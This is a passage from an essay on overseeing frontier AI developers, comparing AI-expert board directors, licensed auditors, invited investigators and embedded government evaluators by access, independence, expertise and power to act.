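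The case for appointing an AI expert to the board is that at least one director should be able to tell when managers have avoided a question. A director who has run model evaluations might ask how many times the testers tried to get round the safeguards, and recognise that "extensive testing" is not an answer. She needs at least interactional expertise, and a short briefing won't give her much of it. Gesser and colleagues accept that a company that finds a suitable candidate should not be put off appointing one, but they say that only a very small percentage of companies depend on AI so fundamentally that they need such a director. Frontier developers are clearly in that group, while a supermarket chain that uses AI to order stock probably isn't.

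A frontier developer could reduce the deference by appointing two experts with different backgrounds to its board, perhaps a security specialist and someone who has studied how AI products harm people. When they disagreed, the other directors would have to think about why. The developer could also let the outside auditor report directly to the board, without managers editing the report first.

### Access, independence, expertise and power

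The arrangements differ most in who controls access and who can act on a finding.

| Arrangement | Access | Independence | Range of expertise | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed auditor, in the Great American AI Act draft | "Sufficient" company materials | Developer retains it; CAISI can revoke its licence | Mainly technical, with some law | Can refer violations, but its advice is optional |
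| Invited investigators, such as METR's team | Whatever the company agrees to share | No fee, but a need for future invitations | Specialists in how AI agents behave | None |
| Embedded evaluators, in the SAFE AI Act draft | Continuous, starting before internal use | Government staff who may grow close to the company | Mainly technical | Commerce Secretary can block a release |
| Company board | Potentially everything | Directors' duties are to the company | Mainly business, finance and law | Can dismiss executives and stop a release |

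A board has the best access and can act fastest, but its duty is to the company, so it may accept a risk that falls mostly on other people. Embedded evaluators would come closest to matching its access while working for the public. They could also make private auditors more useful by telling them which records exist and which tests the company dropped. For rare skills, such as judging a laboratory procedure, bringing in an auditor for a few weeks would make more sense than stationing a chemist permanently at every developer.

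None of these arrangements gives a regular role to people who work with AI systems or are subject to their decisions. An evaluator employed by a developer would see how the developer tests a model, but not what happens when a welfare office uses it. Legislators could require auditors to examine complaints from deployers and the public alongside the developer's records, and to interview some of the people who complained.
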